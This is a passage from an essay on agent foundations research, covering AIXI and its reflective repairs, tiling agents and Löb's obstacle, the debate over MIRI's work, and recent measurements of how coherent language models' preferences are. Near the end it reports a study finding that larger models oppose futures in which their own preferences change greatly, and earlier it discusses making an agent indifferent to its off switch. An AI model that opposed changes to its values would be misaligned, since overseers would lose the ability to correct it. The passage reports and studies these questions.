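A more interesting repair changes how AIXI treats its own past actions. In the usual definition, if an electrode forces the agent to act badly, it still assumes that it will control its later actions, and learns nothing about electrodes. The repaired agent recalculates what it would have done at each earlier step and compares this with what it sees itself doing. Its hypotheses must then explain any mismatch. After engineers have harmlessly interfered with its hardware a few times, it can learn that physical objects alter its actions, and infer that an anvil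 would alter them permanently. It never represents itself as a machine, and it doesn't need an undefined R. The argument assumes that the harmless interference comes before any fatal damage and that the physical machine approximates AIXI very closely.

Nobody had properly established the original criticism, that AIXI fails as an embedded agent (one that is part of its own environment). Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof and couldn't find one. He and Hutter then analyzed the most direct repair, which others had mostly assumed would fail. In this repair, called "joint AIXI", each hypothesis predicts the agent's actions and percepts together, as one sequence obeying one set of rules.

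They tested joint AIXI on an environment that returns the agent's last action as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. Its forecast probabilities don't sum to 1 because some programs stop printing, and rescaling them to sum to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. The sequences on which it fails come from an imagined adversary, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. It is still unknown whether joint AIXI would behave sensibly in ordinary environments. An exact specification made it possible to check the criticism, but people repeated it for years without doing so.

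Benja Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor had taken a different approach at MIRI in 2015, giving both the agent and its hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about what programs using the same oracle will output. A program could query the oracle about whether it will output 0 or 1 and then output the opposite, making any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this by giving either answer with equal probability. Sharing the oracle puts the agent on the same level as the environments it considers, so it can reason about other agents as powerful as itself.

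Surprisingly, the added oracle may make the agent easier to approximate. There is a reflective oracle whose answers a computer can find by successive guesses that eventually settle, although there is no general way to tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter say this is better than any result shown for AIXI itself. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) extended the result from oracles that handle two symbols to oracles that handle more.

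Reflective AIXI is the best case for AIXI as a useful idealization, because researchers removed one false assumption and kept most of the theory. Sommerfeld did the same with Bohr's model of the atom, but his version also predicted spectral lines that physicists could measure. Reflective AIXI has had no comparable success. It still needs unlimited computing power, and researchers have not agreed on how to choose among reflective oracles. Removing nearly all of AIXI's assumptions at once has not worked well either. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is just a collection of bits inside the environment's computation, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

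Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026) observes that agent foundations researchers often use AIXI as a negative example. That is a reasonable use of an idealized model, but it isn't quite the use in Yudkowsky's analogy, since physicists correct the perfect sphere and keep using it.

### Trusting a successor

Wyeth and Hutter don't know how reflective AIXI would reason about improving itself. MIRI studied self-improvement with the tiling agent, which must confirm that a successor shares its goals before building it.

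With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate a proposed successor exactly and approve it if the results were good. But an agent can simulate only something smaller than itself, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last. Yudkowsky gives this as an example of simplifying away the confusing part of a problem, which here is how to trust a successor that is at least as capable as the agent and whose choices it can't foresee. He advises turning whatever the simplification removed into a new requirement. In this case, the agent must approve its successor from general facts about how the successor reasons, without knowing exactly what it will do. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

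In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to meet this requirement with logic. Their agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action serves its goal. Suppose its successor would use the same axioms. The agent then knows that the successor will press a button only after proving "pressing this button is safe". Call that sentence φ, and write □φ for "T proves φ". To trust the successor, the agent needs to prove □φ → φ, which means that whatever T proves safe is safe.

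By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. The proof is short:

1. Gödel's methods allow us to construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves ψ, then φ", or □ψ → φ.
2. If T proves ψ, it proves □ψ → φ. It can also check its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ, and therefore φ. T can follow this reasoning, which gives □ψ → □φ.
3. Now suppose T proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 2 gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ.
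4. T therefore proves □ψ, and from that and step 3 it proves φ.

An agent that trusted its successor's future proofs about the button could thus prove the button safe without examining it. One that extended this trust to every sentence could prove that 0 = 1. An agent can safely trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor then needs a successor with still weaker axioms, and the lineage eventually ends. Each generation can prove less than the last, much as each generation of simulating agents was smaller than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

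Unlimited computing power doesn't cause the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and time. That version also lets two programs that search for proofs about each other cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even if their code is different. The obstacle might instead come from the use of logic. Yudkowsky accepted that it might not affect agents that reason with probabilities, and challenged anyone who thought so to show how such agents would avoid it. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not produce an agent that tiles.

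*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up the problem for updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Committing to pay is worth $45 on average, but most agents refuse once the coin lands heads, so they would have wanted to rewrite themselves before the toss. An updateless agent pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself in this case.

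In the simplest theorem from Demski and colleagues, the agent chooses a response to every possible observation in one calculation, and only its outward behavior is assumed to affect how well it does. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan then produces the same behavior without the rewriting. The two plans are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof takes a few lines. As Yudkowsky's warning would suggest, Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation and so never has to trust a decision made in another.

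An agent that chooses one action at a time does face the problem. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion, red is the better bet, and it may end up with $5 instead of $10. It would then have a good reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues first excluded such cases by assuming that the agent's individual choices fit its best overall plan. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to assuming the trust they wanted to explain.

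Their best theorem uses narrower assumptions. As Vingean reflection requires, the agent knows the rule it will use to choose later but not which action the rule will select. However, each rewrite can change only one response and can't trigger further rewrites. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. They admit that this nearly violates the requirement of Vingean reflection, and describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

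None of the theorems covers an agent with limited computing power, and updateless decision theory makes that case especially hard because it judges actions by the beliefs the agent started with. AIXI also depends on its starting beliefs, but it updates them. Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction, a 2016 theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them, but in that theory an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything. They conjecture that further conditions would let the agent benefit from what it works out later, and that a tiling theorem would follow. They expect even that theorem to be "woefully unrealistic".

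## Whether the results carry over to AI systems as built

In 2016, while deciding whether to fund MIRI, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked four of its technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review some agent foundations papers anonymously. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered the reviews of three papers, although Open Philanthropy later said it had reviewed five. Open Philanthropy concluded, in a judgment it called "particularly tentative", that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work.

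### Heuristics, limits and simple cores

One of the three papers dealt with how a theorem prover could trust its own proofs, a problem close to the one Löb's theorem creates for tiling agents. An adviser doubted that real AI systems would ever face this problem, expecting them to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it helps but aren't fundamentally theorem provers. Soares replied that if heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. Anyone designing heuristics that can reason about themselves would therefore want to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable.

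This reply assumes that the heuristics approximate the proof-based agent. They might approximate something else, or nothing that anyone has defined. Limited agents also sometimes succeed because of their limits. Neyman's players with small memories, for example, cooperate where perfect reasoners can't. Another adviser thought the obstacle would probably disappear for agents that judge their own reliability from evidence, as people do. Soares agreed with most of that review, and added that humans more or less manage to trust themselves. He thought his real disagreement with the advisers was about two other questions. He expected it to be harder than they did to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and easier to influence which kind of system people would build first through basic research.

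A second paper presented a forerunner of logical induction. The adviser who read it objected that its guarantee applies only in the limit. With finite computing time, the system could be certain of something it hadn't proved and still meet the guarantee, as long as it would correct this given more time. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and offered work on Q-learning as a model for such research. Q-learning is a common way of training AI by reward, and it systematically overestimates how good situations are. Researchers understood the flaw, designed a version called double Q-learning that fixes it, and found that the new version also improved deep neural networks. Soares thought this was good research that other people were likely to do anyway.

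In this example, working on the simple case first had a small success. The correction carried over because the simple algorithm and the neural network share the step that causes the error, just as a ball in a trough obeys the same two equations as a ball on a slope. But nobody had identified a step that MIRI's ideal reasoners shared with a system people were building.

Yudkowsky didn't expect the mathematics itself to apply to real systems. In an email that Open Philanthropy saw before the reviews, he wrote that usable techniques would probably have "very simple cores" that take about three paragraphs to explain, and that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later". He used an AI's off switch to illustrate how such a technique might develop. People first joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch. Then someone realizes that making an agent indifferent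 to whether the switch is used is an unsolved problem. Researchers then find a solution that assumes unlimited computing power, and much later one that works with whatever machine learning techniques people are using. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for such indifference failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress, because students who had seen it fail would know there was a problem to solve.

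On this view, it is unfair to complain that no engineer uses MIRI's theorems. But the view also makes it harder to tell whether the research is succeeding. To show that it is, its defenders would have to name a simple core and show that somebody built a better system because of it.

### The missing precedent

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained in 2017 why he doubted that agent foundations would let people describe what an advanced AI system is doing. He agreed with MIRI that people should worry if they can't describe this, that AIXI is an unsatisfying account of how an AI should reason, and that some mistakes in an AI's design could be catastrophic. But as he understood it, the research sought a complete set of axioms for some aspect of good reasoning, and he could find no case in which such a set had helped anyone predict, explain, fix or avoid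 a problem in an actual AI system.

Dewey used AIXI and Solomonoff induction as his main examples because they had been available for years. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. The 2015 MIRI essay about the Jupiter-sized computer similarly mentions that DeepMind's founders named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which built on AIXI, as one of four signs that the time was right to start working on general AI. Dewey considered inspiration a much weaker argument than the one MIRI was making.

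He also worried that practical systems would have to replace the axioms' impossible calculations with feasible approximations, which might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. Dewey said he had gathered no evidence on this. Chess programs are evidence against the worry, since they search only to a fixed depth yet keep much of what makes the full game tree useful. Russell and Subramanian's deadline example supports the worry, because the best procedure for an infinitely fast machine is a poor choice for a slow one.

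Dewey put two numbers on his doubts:

- About 20% was his credence that the research, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI around the time advanced AI became possible. This assumed that relatively little other alignment research took place.
- About 10% was his credence once he allowed for a reasonable amount of other research. He thought this was the number that should guide decisions.

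Dewey gave both numbers on the assumption that the theory had already reached a high level of maturity, so they leave out the chance that MIRI wouldn't get that far. The drop from 20% to 10% reflects his hopes for training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system wouldn't need to copy human judgment perfectly, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would object to being killed. Dewey nevertheless wanted some agent foundations work to continue, partly because few other funders or researchers were likely to support it.

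He counted AI researchers' lack of interest as further evidence, while admitting that it could mislead. He believed MIRI had made a real advance in philosophical decision theory, and few professional philosophers had taken that up either. But other MIRI topics, such as designing AI that accepts correction, had attracted outside researchers, so he doubted that MIRI's unusual style fully explained the lack of interest.

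Soares answered that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and backward search through possible futures. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful theory. He also pointed to the C programming language to show how much early design choices can matter. Its designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later this was still a major source of security flaws. The reply about AIXI is reasonable, but it is in tension with Arbital's choice of AIXI as the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agents, because if AIXI adds little for someone who already knows the ideas it combines, those ideas deserve most of the credit.

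### Four different defenses

Supporters and critics were often arguing about different claims. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, separated four cases for the research:

| Case | What the research has to provide | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that is useful for AI safety | The same insight might help people build dangerous AI sooner |
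| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Clearer concepts may be too far removed from real systems to help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced system will do | Even an exact theory might not help anyone align a system |

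They call a theory precise if people can build at least two levels on top of it. Their example is an economic theory that starts with one person's preferences and builds up to markets, then inflation. Like a helpful analogy, an imprecise theory supports at most one level.

The last two cases in the table, precise specification and prediction, differ in how many AI systems the theory must cover. For precise specification, the theory must let people satisfactorily understand and predict how at least one system will act, and the builders may choose which one. Prediction needs a theory that does this for every system, including those that nobody designed to be understood.

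MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who defended prediction, although some critics seemed to attribute that view to MIRI researchers. They did find one supporter outside MIRI, the safety researcher John Wentworth. The lack of precedent that Dewey pointed out is strong evidence against precise specification and prediction, because someone would have to apply those theories to a machine. It is weaker evidence against deconfusion, whose benefits might be real but hard to trace. However, the case for deconfusion also includes the claim that people have no hope of aligning advanced AI while they remain so confused. This is close to claim (b) on the rolling sphere page, that the ideal has to come first, and examples of mathematics clearing up confusion are not enough to support it.

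### "A big neural net that I trained for a long time"

In the comments on the 2015 MIRI essay, Soares asked Cannell to imagine asking a programmer from the future, who knows how to build general AI, how the system models the world at several levels, from particles up to people. Soares strongly expected the programmer to explain the setup and then walk him through how the system discovers general relativity. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say, "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

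In 2026 that is nearly the right answer. The leading systems are large neural networks, trained on enormous amounts of text and then by reward. They can repair software and do research on the web, though nobody wrote down the world-modeling algorithm that Soares wanted to see. Developers know a great deal about how to train them but much less about how they work inside. The adviser was right to predict in 2016 that people were unlikely to have a principled understanding of how practical AI systems reason. MIRI's basic research also did not change which kind of system came first.

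So people did not need to understand the ideal to build capable AI. MIRI's main concern was whether they could build it safely without that understanding, and the success of neural networks doesn't settle this.

MIRI has largely left agent foundations research, which was its focus from 2013. Between 2017 and 2020 it concentrated on a more engineering-heavy approach to alignment, and in January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* cites growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively more hope that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. Its *May 2024 Newsletter* attributes some of the pessimism to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which impressed some of the staff more than they had expected. Soares and Yudkowsky had also concluded that humanity should find ways to make people smarter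 before attempting technical alignment.

These reasons are about time and difficulty. None of them is that ideal agents were the wrong simplification, so someone could accept them all and still believe claim (b). But a claim about what has to come first is of little practical use if its supporters think there is no time to do that work.

MIRI said that its agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee's claim is about influence on researchers' thinking, but Dewey had asked for a system that someone had fixed.

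The research continues on a smaller scale. Demski and two colleagues published *Understanding Trust* in 2025. Wyeth and Hutter published papers on AIXI in 2025, and Wyeth published another in 2026. ALTER (2024), an organization that had hosted some of this work, described continuing research on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe their environment. It hoped a new British government funding program would support mathematical AI research of this kind.

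### Do more capable models come closer to the ideal?

Applied to AI, Laymon's test implies that ideal agents could still be a good guide to neural networks if networks behave more like them as they improve. Decision theory supplies one such ideal, the expected utility maximizer. Suppose an agent can compare any two outcomes in a finite list, and its preferences never run in a circle, with x over y, y over z and z over x. One can then give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. An expected utility maximizer also ranks gambles by their average utility.

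Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this structure in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed each model pairs of descriptions, in both orders, and asked which it preferred. Because models don't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

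P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

Larger models fit this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a circular preference, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Larger models' ratings of gambles also came closer to the average utility of the possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed greatly. A tiling agent would share that attitude, but Mazeika and colleagues note that they have not shown that models actively resist such changes.

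Most of these choices had no consequences for the models, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models begin the task they chose. In one experiment, each model chose 900 times which question to answer. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the rate of circular preferences.

Part of this trend might come from a simpler improvement, a weaker tendency to favor the option in a particular position regardless of its content. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat this bias as a failure of reflexivity, which requires that two labels for the same alternative be equally likely to be chosen. When the options appear in random order, the bias creates circular preferences. After Wang and colleagues excluded the six models with the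 strongest position bias, the correlation for questions was −0.60, though the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because a chooser with circular preferences is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair, but a model that stops favoring the first option hasn't necessarily acquired better-organized goals.

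Consistent rankings are also a weak requirement. To evaluate gambles, an agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested such judgments in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by asking six models to estimate what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay $300 for one flight and $220 for another, an $80 payment should make up for getting the second instead of the first. The models' answers had large and persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could explain. However, these were estimates of a person's preferences, and a model might be more consistent about its own.

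An expected utility maximizer should also work harder for something it wants more, if it has little reason to avoid the extra effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models and found them very consistent. A utility model fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the others. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the work won a competition. Each model did the task once for an outcome it ranked high and once for one it ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance.

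The models could do better, since simply urging them to make an effort produced the preferred work 76.8% of the time. They also responded to the sponsor, writing worse when the money would go to something harmful. The preferences in the choice experiments were therefore stable, but they didn't motivate the models the way reward motivates AIXI. A theory of utility maximizers would have predicted the models' rankings fairly well but done badly at predicting the quality of their writing.

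Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of consistency. They gave models the same problem many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias comes from mistakes a model makes consistently, and variance from mistakes that change between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while another has 0.01 and 0.03. The second model has one-tenth the total error, but its error-incoherence is 75%, compared with 25% for the first.

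The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder problems tend to need more reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. The long attempts were more incoherent, though their average accuracy was similar. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence usually fell slightly, so longer reasoning may be more a sign of incoherence than its cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion.

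As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which the researchers took as a sign that networks learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

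Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concluded that failures of advanced AI would look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that a superintelligence with almost no bias and slightly more variance would count as highly incoherent, while a rock would count as coherent. He also pointed out that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it was a poor stand-in for a wrong goal. One of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and the revised paper uses a narrower term.

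Error-incoherence can't show whether a model has a stable goal. A chess player who always wants to win but blunders differently in every game has perfectly consistent preferences and high error-incoherence.
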